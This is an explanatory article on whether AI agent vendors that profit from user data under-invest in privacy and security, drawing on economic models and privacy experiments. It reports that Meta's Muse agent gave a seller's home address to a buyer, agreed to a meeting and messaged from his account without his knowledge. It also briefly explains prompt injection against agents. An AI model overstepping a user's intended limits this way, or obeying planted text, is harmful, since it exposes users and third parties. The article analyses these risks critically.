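# Why AI agent vendors that depend on user data may under-invest in privacy and security

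## AI agents' access to personal data and the argument about vendors' incentives

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads data and uses tools to act for a user, often without step-by-step approval. The vendor is the company that offers the agent to users, whether or not it also builds the underlying model. Some vendors earn revenue from the data that passes through their products or use it to improve their models. Critics argue that these vendors have weak incentives to limit what an agent can access or to protect what it collects. The result is usually called under-investment, which means spending less on privacy or security than would be best for users, third parties and the vendor combined.

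In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale. Within a day, a stranger came to Robb's home to collect it. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to the deal, given the buyer his home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived, according to the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

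*Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Guardian's reporting, which traced the episode to a permission setting. When Robb asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, he could choose "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always." He chose "Allow Always", expecting Muse to still check with him before accepting an offer. The setting instead let Muse answer every later Marketplace message with any information he had supplied, including his address, which he had given as the pickup location. *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026), a post for the security firm Malwarebytes, explains that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or to commit its user to a meeting. Robb later told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked friends to test it. By his account, it gave the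 address to five of them.

Nobody hacked anything here, and nothing in the reports suggests that Meta made money from the address. A vendor with any revenue model could have released the same button; OpenAI offers an "Always allow" choice in ChatGPT, alongside narrower ones. The buyer had never agreed to deal with an agent. He had brought his wife and daughter, waited 20 minutes, and believed throughout that he was writing to Robb.

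### How an agent reaches data

An AI agent runs the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model requests a tool, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input for the next round, so the model receives whatever the agent reads.

AI agents can get access to personal data in several ways. Users can connect accounts, such as email or a calendar. The agent can operate a web browser and see any page that the user's logins open. It can remember earlier conversations. It can also call tools run by other companies, which may receive some of the user's data. Meta's Muse uses all of these. The company's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate cloud computer for each user, with a browser, stored credentials for connected services, a memory for details the user mentioned only once, and a checkout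 service from the payments company Stripe. Ordinary errands can require a lot of personal data. *AI Agents and Memory*, an essay from the US think tank New America, gives the example of renewing a driver's licence, for which an agent might need a person's calendar, medical records and bank statements.

Under least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a program gets only the access its current task needs. A phone app, for example, can write only to its own part of the file system. Agents mostly break this rule. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task calls for them. The paper attributes this partly to the lack of a developer who sets permissions in advance, as one does for a phone app. An agent has only a user, who types a request in ordinary language and may know nothing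 about security. This is an alternative to the explanation that vendors give agents wide access because they earn revenue from user data.

Wide access matters most when someone sets out to abuse it. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes the agent act against its user. It works because the model receives the user's instructions and the web page or email it is processing as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. A message from a Marketplace buyer could carry such text, and the attacker may then get the user's email and bank records if the agent can reach them, but only the listing if it can reach nothing else. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) therefore ranks access control as the primary defence, since it limits exposure before any leak can occur. Data can also leak without an attacker. *Towards Automating Data Access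 Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a travel-booking tool whose vague request for "relevant user data" may lead a model to share more than the booking requires.

A vendor that tightens access may ship a less capable product, though, whether or not it has an interest in the data. *GapLeak* (2026) tested web agents across three frameworks and six models and found that defences based on least privilege only partly reduced disclosure and also lowered task success. Agents instructed to use less data could still reach the more sensitive sources.

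### What vendors decide and how they earn

A vendor makes three decisions about this data that public debate tends to blur together. It decides which accounts, files, messages and functions the agent may read or use (breadth of access), how much of what the agent sees to keep and reuse (data collection), and how much to spend on making the data hard for others to obtain or misuse (data protection effort).

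The amount of data a vendor collects, the access its agent has, and how well the vendor protects the data can vary independently. Robb's trouble came from access alone. Meta has announced a version of Muse's cloud computer, due later in 2026, that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so that Meta itself could not read the contents. That would sharply reduce collection but leave access as wide as before, and prompt injection would still be a danger. Montana's attorney general is leading a multi-state investigation that concerns protection, over reports that Muse showed users other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). A vendor could also collect a great deal of data and protect it very well. The claims that data-dependent vendors collect too much and that they protect too little therefore need separate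 support.

How far a vendor depends on user data varies with what it sells.

| Way of earning | How it pays | Dependence on user data |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Users pay a fee | Low: the agent needs access to work, but the vendor need not keep what it sees |
| Business contracts | Firms pay for their staff or customers to use the agent or model | Low: a contract can forbid reuse |
| Commissions | The vendor takes a share of purchases the agent makes | Moderate: the agent must be able to buy, and knowing a user's tastes helps |
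| Advertising | Advertisers pay for attention and for well-aimed messages | High: profiles make the aim better |
| Training data | No direct payment; better models bring in later revenue | High: the data is the input |

Large vendors mix sources of revenue. Meta's Muse is free for most uses, with paid plans above that. Meta states that it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions train its models. EMARKETER's *Meta makes Facebook Marketplace more merchant-friendly with standalone seller app* explains that Marketplace takes no cut of sales but keeps people on Facebook longer, which helps Meta sell advertising. An agent that made selling there easier could therefore earn Meta advertising money even if no conversations reached its advertising systems.

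### The argument in steps

The critics' case runs as follows.

1. Wider access is worth money to the vendor. It makes the agent more useful, and it brings a data-dependent vendor more material for advertising or training.
2. Much of the harm falls on users and on people who never agreed to anything. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who decides.
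3. Users cannot see how the vendor handles their data, so they cannot reward the careful vendors and leave the careless ones.
4. The law does not close the gap.
5. Vendors therefore make access too wide and protection too weak.

Access to personal data is commercially valuable to vendors, which is the easiest part of the argument to accept. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about", as quoted in Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, add that what an agent learns over years improves its service and so makes leaving harder. But users also benefit from access, so vendors' profit from it does not show that access is too wide. In the economic sense, access is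 too wide only where the extra harm outweighs the extra usefulness.

AI agents can also harm people who don't use them. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, discusses people who have never opened Muse but whose friends and relatives feed details about them into its memory. These people cannot change a setting or cancel a subscription. Users at least see a permission screen, though Robb saw one and misread it.

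It is far harder to observe what happens to data after the agent has read it. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that users can withdraw access later but that there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the problem that companies can define a purpose broadly, for example as "improving services", which weakens legal rules that limit data to what the purpose requires.

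### Who makes the argument

The best-known advocate of this argument is Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. Whittaker told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*, that an agent would need a user's Signal contacts and messages, and that "access is an attack vector". In 2026 Whittaker made the same point about a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, that Microsoft's Copilot could do a family's Christmas shopping by following its group chats. Whittaker replied that the system would need a credit card, a browser, Signal, a home address, a calendar and the ability to message siblings. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* quotes Whittaker from a Bloomberg interview as saying that this would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal.

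Signal has a stake here, since an agent that reads messages on the phone defeats Signal's encryption. Whittaker's explanation of vendors' motives also differs from the argument about their dependence on user data. Whittaker told Nolan that companies have spent so heavily on infrastructure that they must keep justifying their valuations to investors, which leads to "a lot of reckless deployments that bypass security teams". That pressure would also apply to a vendor funded entirely by subscriptions.

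On 9 January 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, a post about companies that develop models and sell access to them. They wrote that these companies' "business incentive to constantly ingest additional data can be at odds with" their obligations to protect it, and that customers may reveal internal documents, or their own users' data, while using a model. They offered little evidence, only a footnote on users' worries and press reports of leaks from chatbots, and the post predates agents like Muse. Most of the post warns that the law applies to these firms. The FTC had already made companies delete models and algorithms developed with unlawfully obtained data, and its staff wrote that companies that break privacy promises may be liable, so they evidently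 thought that enforcement partly counters this incentive.

Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, recall that large companies adopted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, because it made business sense. When high-quality training data later grew scarce, companies came under pressure to use privately held data, and some quietly changed their terms of service to allow it. The major platforms still kept encrypted messages out of training when the researchers wrote, but the researchers worried that the platforms might reconsider.

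The harshest view of vendors comes from research on prompt privacy, which aims to hide sensitive details in a user's request before it leaves their device. *PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into two kinds. Some are intrinsic, because a model must receive a request in readable form to answer it. Others are "manufactured by the incentives of the platforms that operate the agents", since a profile built for personalisation can later be used for advertising. The paper calls the vendor "the very party against whom protection is needed", and its tool is designed to protect against a vendor that answers correctly while quietly profiling the user. This vendor behaviour is an assumption made to design the defence, though the paper cites measurement studies that support it.

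### The counter-claim, and two meanings of "under-invest"

One counterargument is that a firm that depends on user data has strong reasons to protect it. A leak drives away the people who supply the data, and a stolen dataset is worth less once rivals or criminals have a copy. Knodel and colleagues describe a case that gives this some support. In 2016, Apple and Facebook publicly refused government requests to weaken their encryption, at a time when protecting users suited their business. Meta also advertises a separate program that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it hides passwords from the agent.

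This reply is a much stronger argument that vendors will protect data than that they will collect less of it. A vendor can keep thieves out and still mine the data itself. Even on protection the argument is limited, because a vendor weighs its own losses and not everyone's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $25 million of harm, of which $6 million would fall on the vendor. A vendor that considers only its own accounts will skip it. Any vendor faces this calculation, whatever it sells. Dependence on data changes the calculation in two opposite ways, because a safeguard that also limits collection reduces the vendor's revenue, while a leak hurts the vendor more when the data is worth more to it. Formal models and measurement are needed to determine which effect is larger.

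"Under-invest" can mean that a vendor spends less on privacy and security than is best for society, as in the $10 million example. Showing this requires estimating the harm that further spending would prevent, including harm to outsiders, and comparing it with the cost. The word can also mean that a vendor that depends on user data spends less than a vendor with another revenue model would. Showing that requires comparing vendors that have different revenue models but are similar in size, product and age. A large advertising company could spend more on security per user than a subscription start-up and still spend less than is best for society. A finding that advertising-funded products share more data than paid ones would be relevant to the comparison, but it would not show whether either kind of vendor spends enough.

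## What economic models predict

Before AI agents reached the market, economists had modelled how much data firms collect and how well they protect it. The results support the critics more strongly on collection than on protection, and some of the models' assumptions fit agents better than others.

### Why firms may undersupply security

Anderson and Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that systems tend to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure. They cited disputed card transactions, where American banks generally had to refund the customer or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that a customer who complained was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attributed this to moral hazard,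 meaning that people are careless when others bear the consequences of their mistakes. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. A vendor's security budget may therefore be a poor measure of its effort to protect user data.

Externalities can also lead vendors to under-invest in security. In 2000 the economist Hal Varian noticed that people spent less on antivirus software than they might have. A typical virus of the time used infected machines to attack a company's website. A computer owner might pay $20 to protect their own hard disk, but not to prevent an attack on Microsoft. An agent vendor likewise has less incentive to prevent a leak that would hurt the people who write to its users more than it would hurt the vendor.

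Buyers struggle to tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson and Moore compare this to George Akerlof's used-car market. Suppose 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls towards $1,000. Software vendors can promise security, but buyers who have no reason to believe them will not pay extra. Often the vendor does not know how secure its product is either. This problem is probably worse with agents, because resistance to prompt injection depends on how a model reacts to text that nobody has written yet.

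A company's incentive to invest in security also depends on how established its platform is. A company building a new platform has to please both its customers and the makers of add-on products, and security makes this harder. Anderson and Moore observe that platform companies commonly ignore security at this stage, then add too much of it later to lock in their customers. Agent vendors competing for their first users are at the early stage.

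None of these pressures depends on how a vendor earns its money, so critics who single out data-dependent vendors need a model in which the source of revenue affects investment in privacy and security.

### Collecting more and protecting more

*Digital Privacy* (Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot, 2023) presents a model in which a firm that earns more from data collects more of it than a similar firm that earns from usage, but also protects it more. This result conflicts with the simple argument that firms that depend on user data will protect it less.

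The model has one firm, many identical users and many potential attackers. The firm moves first. It picks ξ (xi), the share of each user's activity that it records and stores, and C, its level of protection. Users see both choices and decide how much to use the service, while attackers decide whether to go after the data. A user who is active at level a gets the following benefit:

U = a − ½a² + βaā + (ρ − ω)ξa

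The first two terms are the ordinary benefit of using the service, minus a cost that grows with use. The third is the benefit of other people's presence, where ā is average activity and β (beta) is the strength of the effect. The last term concerns the ξa units of data the firm holds on the user. Each unit improves the service by ρ (rho) and exposes the user to ω (omega) attackers.

An attacker who gets in gains ξā and pays γC, where γ (gamma) is low for some attackers and high for others. Attackers enter as long as the gain covers the cost, so their number is ω = ξā/C. More stored data draws them in and more protection keeps them out. Users respond by cutting back when attackers multiply, and activity settles at this level:

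a = C(1 + ρξ) / (C(1 − β) + ξ²)

Each user's surplus, the net benefit from the service, is then ½a². Protection always raises activity. Recording raises activity at first because the service improves, but later lowers it because it attracts attackers.

The firm's profit is:

Π = (1 − P)a + Pξa − ψC

P runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the firm depends on data for revenue. At P = 0 it earns only from usage, through subscriptions or commissions. At P = 1 it earns only by selling data or services based on data, as many free weather apps do with location records. Advertising companies fall in between, since people have to be active to see the ads. A company's P can change as it ages. Fainmesser and colleagues note that start-ups generally focus on increasing user activity, which impresses investors, and start making money from data later. ψ (psi) is the cost of a unit of protection.

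Theorem 1 gives the firm's most profitable choices:

ξ* = ( −(1 − P)ρ − P + |P − (1 − P)ρ| × √(ψ / (ψ − Pρ)) ) / (2Pρ)

C* = ξ*/(1 − β) × ( −ξ* + √( (1 + ρξ*)(1 − P(1 − ξ*)) / ψ ) )

The share ξ* lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 once Pρ reaches ψ. Neither ξ* nor C* falls as P rises, because collection and protection reinforce each other. A firm that stores more data attracts more attackers, and its users cut back their activity. Protection restores some of that activity, and that activity is worth more to a firm that also profits from the resulting data.

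Better protection does not make these users better off. The figures below do not appear in the paper. They come from putting ρ = 0.1, ψ = 0.1 and β = 0 into its formulas, so these users gain only a little from the data the firm stores. Harm per user is the number of attackers multiplied by the data each one obtains, or (ξa)²/C.

| Reliance on data (P) | Share recorded (ξ) | Protection (C) | Attackers (ω) | Activity (a) | Harm per user | User surplus |
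|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 2.00 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The firm at P = 0.6 buys more than three times as much protection as the firm at P = 0.45, and slightly fewer attackers get in. Its users still suffer more than twice the harm, because each attacker finds 0.77 units of data per user, compared with 0.28 at the other firm. Users are best off with the firm that stores no data and so has none to protect. A regulator who ranked these firms by security would put the one with the worst-off users first and the one with the best-off users last.

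At P = 0.45, for example, recording user data raises the firm's profit only from 0.550 to about 0.555, while each user loses about 0.08 of surplus.

The result is different when users gain a lot from stored data. If ρ rises to 0.9 and the other values stay the same, every firm records everything and chooses the same protection, about 3.36, whatever its P. A subscription business therefore protects data no better than a data broker. If users' surplus and the firm's profit count equally, the best level is about 6.07, so each firm provides little more than half the protection it should.

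Which case is closer to an AI agent depends on how much its users gain from data the vendor keeps, rather than data the agent reads and then discards. The second case is closer if the agent needs a long memory of its user, stored in readable form on the vendor's computers. If the memory can be encrypted so that the vendor can't read it, as Meta plans for Muse, users gain less from the vendor's own data collection, as in the first case.

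### When a rule on protection alone hurts users

In Theorem 2, Fainmesser and colleagues compare the firm's data collection and protection with the levels that would be best for users and the firm together. A firm that earns only from usage never collects or protects more than those levels. A firm that earns anything from data never collects too little while protecting too much, but every other combination is possible. In the numerical cases they plotted, usage-driven firms tended to do too little of both, while data-driven firms tended to collect too much and often to protect too much. Protection can be excessive because the firm is paying to guard data it should never have stored. The combination that critics of agent vendors describe, too much collection with too little protection, appeared only in a narrow range of cases, where the firm relied heavily on data and users valued the data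 moderately.

Fainmesser and colleagues show that a regulator can leave users worse off by requiring a minimum level of protection. At P = 0.45 in the table, the firm chooses protection of 0.72. If a rule raises this to 1.0, each unit of stored data attracts fewer attackers, so the firm finds it profitable to store more, and the recorded share rises from 0.31 to 0.41. Harm per user rises from 0.11 to 0.14, and activity falls from 0.91 to 0.89. To make users as well off as they were without the rule, the regulator would have to set the minimum at about 4.8, nearly seven times the firm's own choice.

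With these values of ρ and ψ, a modest minimum hurts users for any P between about 0.09 and 0.51. The range stops at 0.51 because a firm above that point already records everything, so extra protection cannot lead it to record more. The range also depends on the costs, and it disappears if protection is cheap enough or users gain enough from stored data.

Fainmesser and colleagues propose that the regulator set minimum protection at the level that is best for society, and add either a tax on each unit of data collected or a fine proportional to the harm attackers cause. The tax or fine removes the firm's incentive to collect more data when protection is stronger. The minimum alone is enough for a firm that earns money only from usage. The researchers concede that measuring the data is the hard part, because the tax has to reflect how revealing the data is, not how much disk space it takes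 up.

### What users see, and what agents can reach

The firm in this model suffers no direct loss when attackers get in. It invests in protection only because users would notice weak protection and use the service less. If no user notices, activity no longer depends on protection, C, but each unit of C still costs ψ, so the most profitable level of protection is zero for every firm, whatever it sells. Fainmesser and colleagues make a milder version of this point: users who don't read the terms do not react to them, and their presence pulls the firm's incentives further from users' interests. The finding that data-driven firms protect more therefore holds only to the extent that users respond to vendors' choices. Agents give users little to respond to, as Robb's misreading of Muse's permission screen suggests.

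The model has no separate variable for access. In the model, attackers target the firm's stored data, so a firm that stores nothing is safe. An agent's user is at risk even if the vendor stores nothing, because prompt injection works through the agent's live access. One could instead interpret ξ as the breadth of that access. Much of the mechanism would carry over, because wider access improves the service and gives attackers more to take. But ρ would then be high for almost any agent, so the example with ρ = 0.9 would apply. In that example, vendors open up access fully and protect it too little, whatever their source of revenue.

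The model includes only harm from outsiders, so it leaves out the disclosure of Robb's address and a vendor's use of its own records to steer a user towards particular purchases. Adding harm from the vendor itself would strengthen the case against data collection and make a high C less reassuring to users.

One extension is relevant to companies that add an agent to services they already run. In an example about mergers, Fainmesser and colleagues find that users lose when merged businesses decide jointly how much data to collect. Users avoid this loss if the businesses pool their databases but keep their collection decisions and data revenues separate. At a company such as Meta, it would therefore matter whether the team that runs the agent is also responsible for revenue elsewhere in the company.

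### Rival vendors and observant users

*A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) models competition between two firms with rival products. Each firm fixes a share σ (sigma) of the weak points in its systems, at a cost of ½kσ², where k scales the cost. Hackers prefer large targets, so a firm with n customers can expect h(1 − σ)²n successful attacks, where h is what a hacker gains per customer. Each successful attack costs the firm Δ (delta) and each of its customers L. A share µ (mu) of customers can see how secure each firm is and consider this when choosing between them. The other customers can't see it, but attacks harm them too.

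When the two firms charge prices, they always buy too little security. The best level for society and the level that firms choose are:

Best: σ = h(L + 2Δ) / (2k + h(L + 2Δ))

Chosen: σ = h(4Δ − Lµ) / (6k + h(4Δ − Lµ))

Firms under-invest in security partly because they do not bear their customers' losses in full, and partly because security intensifies price competition. An extra customer adds less expected damage to a secure firm, so the firm can charge less. Customers also worry less about being part of a large target when a firm is secure, so a lower price attracts them more readily. Each firm therefore holds back on security to keep prices up. As a result, firms invest less as the share of observant customers rises, and the presence of these customers leaves unobservant ones worse off.

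De Cornière and Taylor's other case covers firms that give the product away and earn an amount R per user by some other means. They call it the advertising regime, but it includes selling users' data, so it fits data-dependent vendors. These firms cannot compete on price, and security becomes a way to win observant users from the rival. They buy too much of it when:

µ × ( R − 4hk²(L + Δ) / (2k + h(L + 2Δ))² ) > τ − b

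τ (tau) measures how strongly users prefer one product over the other, and b is the benefit of being on the same service as other people. If the left side is smaller than the right, the firms under-invest.

If h, k, L, Δ and τ − b all equal 1, as in one of de Cornière and Taylor's plots, these formulas give a best security level of 0.60. Firms that charge prices choose 0.40 if no customer is observant and 0.33 if all are. Ad-funded firms with R = 2 choose 0.50 if no user is observant and about 0.65 if all are, and they exceed the best level once µ is above about 0.6. With R = 10 they exceed it once µ is above about 0.1, and with R = 1 they never reach it.

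An ad-funded firm may therefore over-invest or under-invest, depending, for a given level of revenue, on the share of observant users (µ). For AI agents, that share is likely to be small among consumers. A company buying an agent for its staff can ask its security team to test the product, but someone choosing a free assistant sees an app and a privacy notice. De Cornière and Taylor expect µ to be low in the consumer markets that advertising usually funds, so they expect over-investment there only when the products are close substitutes. Agents may become poorer substitutes for one another over time, because the lock-in that Kapoor and colleagues describe acts like a higher τ.

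The same formulas also give a result that counts against the critics' argument. Even with no observant users (µ = 0), ad-funded firms invest more than firms that charge prices. As µ rises, ad-funded firms invest more and the others invest less. Ad-funded firms therefore invest more at every value of µ, including values where both kinds invest less than is best. The comparison is between a market in which both firms charge and a separate one in which neither does. The market for agents mixes subscriptions, free products and companies that offer both, and de Cornière and Taylor do not model a paid agent competing with a free one.

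These models also assume that nearly all new customers come from the rival. In a variant where each firm can also attract people who would otherwise use neither product, users who notice security can lead firms to invest more in it, even under price competition, because better security brings in newcomers. This variant may fit AI agents better while their market is still growing. Firms in it still invest too little in security, though the size of the shortfall varies.

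The right fine also depends on whether firms compete on price or are funded by ads. Under price competition, it is larger than the total loss to customers, because it has to offset the firms' reluctance to start a price war. With every value set to 1 as before and no observant customers, the fine is 1.25 per breach against customers' losses of 0.5. Ad-funded firms never need a fine larger than the total loss, because they choose the best level of security investment if they compensate users in full for each breach. Fines can also backfire, because a firm that invests more gives observant users less reason to encrypt files or keep sensitive data elsewhere. De Cornière and Taylor found cases where a small fine increased total damage because most users were observant and relaxed their own precautions.

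All of this concerns security alone, since the firms in the model do not choose how much data to collect.

### When one person's data exposes another

Unlike the models so far, *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) allows one user's data to reveal information about another. Its opening example has a platform and two users whose characteristics are closely correlated, so data about one reveals almost everything about the other. Information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values privacy at ½ and the second at v.

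The first user sells, since 1 is more than ½. The platform then knows nearly everything about the second user, who has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. Once the second user's data is for sale, the first user's data adds little, so its price also collapses and the platform gets both users' data for almost nothing.

If v is no more than 1, this outcome is efficient, although the platform keeps nearly all the gain. If v is high, the outcome is very harmful. With v = 3, the platform gains 2 and the users lose 3.5, so the platform and users combined would be better off without the data trade. The example also shows why low prices for data are weak evidence about preferences. People who hand over their data for a free service may care a great deal about privacy but have concluded that refusing would not protect them.

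Competition between platforms does not solve this problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can make it worse. In their model, the harm comes from what the platform itself learns, with no attacker involved. The model therefore covers the vendor's own use of data, which Fainmesser and colleagues leave out.

Even with informed consent, a firm can collect too much personal data. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) models a monopoly that needs each person's consent, and assumes that everyone fully understands what they are agreeing to. The monopoly still collects too much, because data from people who agree lets it infer things about people who do not. The paper adds that data brokers can cause the same result in a market of many small websites, none of which has enough data to be worth analysing alone.

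The two papers differ over what drives the loss. Choi and colleagues treat all consumers as identical, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the damage is limited when users are alike but serious when people who care little about privacy reveal information about those who care a lot.

Both mechanisms should be stronger with AI agents than with the platforms these economists had in mind. A social network may have to infer a non-user's tastes from correlations, whereas an agent with access to an inbox reads the non-user's own words. Unlike the inbox owner, the senders get no free service in return. The non-users whom Krištopaitytė describes are in the position of the second user with a high v.

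Data can also benefit people who never supplied any, by improving products and feeding AI research. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that most economists have worried about too little sharing for this reason. Whether agents collect too much overall depends on the balance between these benefits and the exposure of third parties, and the models measure neither. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that strips out of one person's data whatever it reveals about others. This would be hard to apply to an agent that has to read a friend's message to answer it.

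### Agents that several companies build together

Many agent vendors rent the underlying model from another company and connect it to tools run by still others. Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian of systems whose safety depends on several parties. If safety depends on the weakest effort, adding parties makes the system less reliable. If it depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others free-ride. Access to a user's accounts looks more like the weakest-effort case, since one careless tool can be enough to expose them.

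*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which one company builds an AI system and other firms put it into products. The builder can pay for additional safety training that helps all of its customers, and each customer can train the system further for its own purposes. When something goes wrong, the customer bears the cost. The builder profits from safety only by negotiating higher fees for a safer system, and it captures only part of the gain in that negotiation. It may therefore invest less in safety than would be best even for the industry's own profits.

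The shortfall can be large. Suppose that customers pay flat subscription fees, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the builder's safety data is only partly useful for the customers' tasks (a transfer exponent of one half). If the customers also do some safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the builder puts in a quarter of the effort that would be best for the industry. The customers make up the difference, so the products are no less safe, but many firms pay separately for work that the builder could have done once. Products become less safe when customers rely entirely on the builder's safety training, as small agent vendors probably do.

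Tsoy also finds that competition generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. They may still invest too little for users, because the main analysis does not count consumers' losses from accidents. Tsoy's economic model covers errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, not privacy. It carries over best to prompt injection, because the builder can train the AI model to resist hostile text once for everyone. A company that builds its own AI model and sells an agent based on it does not have this bargaining problem.

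*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models what happens when either the platform or the user decides whether an AI agent may work inside the user's account, for example at an online shop. If the platform decides, it can lock the agent out after the vendor has spent money adapting to the platform. Vendors foresee this and invest less, including in compliance with the platform's requirements. If the user decides, vendors can invest with more confidence, but some of the risk of automated access falls on the platform and on other people. The vendor captures only part of the benefit of reducing that risk, so it spends too little on reducing it.

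This under-investment does not depend on whether the vendor sells data. Zhang and Xu propose certifying agents that meet verifiable standards, such as explicit authorisation, data minimisation and the user's power to revoke access. Certified agents would have a right to enter a platform, which could still refuse uncertified agents. In their simulations, certification reduced the losses from both of the other arrangements, though the parameter values were illustrative and not based on data from any real platform.

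## Experiments and surveys on whether users notice and punish weak privacy

The market rewards a vendor for protecting data only if users notice weak protection and act on it. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, cited in Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), 81% of Americans said the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits. Experiments that observe behavior give a more mixed picture of how much people care. Nearly all test how people react when someone collects or reveals their data, and hardly any test whether people react to weak security.

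### Small rewards and small obstacles

In 2014 a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave bitcoin to all 4,494 of its undergraduates. Athey, Catalini and colleagues used the giveaway as a field experiment in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026). The detailed results below come from an earlier presentation, *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2018).

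The researchers asked students for the email addresses of their closest friends and offered a random half of them pizza in return. Students could protect their friends by typing invalid addresses. Without the pizza, 5.3% of students gave only invalid addresses, and with it about 2.5% did. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the pizza much as the others did. But about 95% of students gave at least one valid address without any reward, so the pizza changed the behavior of only a few. Some invalid addresses may also have come from carelessness, which the pizza could have reduced too. The addresses belonged to the students' friends, who had no say in sharing them, much like people who write to an agent's user.

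Each student also had to choose a digital wallet to hold the bitcoin. The wallets differed in how much they exposed transactions to the public, to an intermediary company and to the government. The researchers listed the wallets in random order. The table gives the share of students who picked the wallet that was most private from each of the three.

| Privacy from | Most private wallet listed first | Most private wallet listed lower |
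|---|---|---|
| The public | 78% | 65% |
| An intermediary company | 29% | 15% |
| The government | 12% | 8% |

Having to scroll past one or two entries deterred almost half of the students who would otherwise have chosen the most privacy from a company. Half of the students also received extra information about the trade-offs. When the best wallet was listed first, this information raised the share choosing the most privacy from the public from 73% to 82%, but lowered the share choosing the most privacy from an intermediary from 38% to 19%. Athey and colleagues conclude that more information does not stop people from acting against their stated preferences. But the comparison of wallets also listed practical drawbacks, such as the difficulty of getting back into a wallet after being locked out. Some students may have understood the choice and preferred a company that, like an agent vendor,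 could let them back in.

In a third test, some students read a reassuring text about email encryption that had no bearing on their wallets. The share who avoided government surveillance fell from 88% to 85%, and the share who avoided exposure to the public fell from 2.3% to 1.2%. Both differences were significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on privacy from the intermediary could easily have been chance. The test is therefore weak evidence that irrelevant reassurance makes people less careful about privacy.

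Susan Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions" to preserve their privacy. In the wallet results, the students were slightly more willing than that. Most chose the wallet that best hid them from the public, though far fewer made the effort to hide from a company.

### Shoppers who could see a privacy rating

If people ignore privacy because they can't see it, showing it to them should change what they buy. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2007), using a shopping search engine that could show a privacy rating of up to four green boxes beside each shop. In a Pittsburgh laboratory, participants used their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy from real shops. They received $45 and could keep the goods and any money left over. Each item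 cost about $15, and the shops with better ratings charged slightly more.

One group saw no ratings. A second saw the same green boxes but learned that they measured accessibility for people with impaired vision, and a third learned that they measured privacy. According to *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), INFORMS's summary of the published version of the study, 47.4% of the group with privacy ratings bought their batteries from a top-rated shop, against 5.6% of the group without ratings. For the sex toy, the shares were 33.3% and zero. In the 2007 paper, shoppers with privacy ratings paid about 4% more than shoppers with no ratings, an average of 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the toy. The accessibility boxes made no significant difference, so the shoppers were not simply drawn to green boxes.

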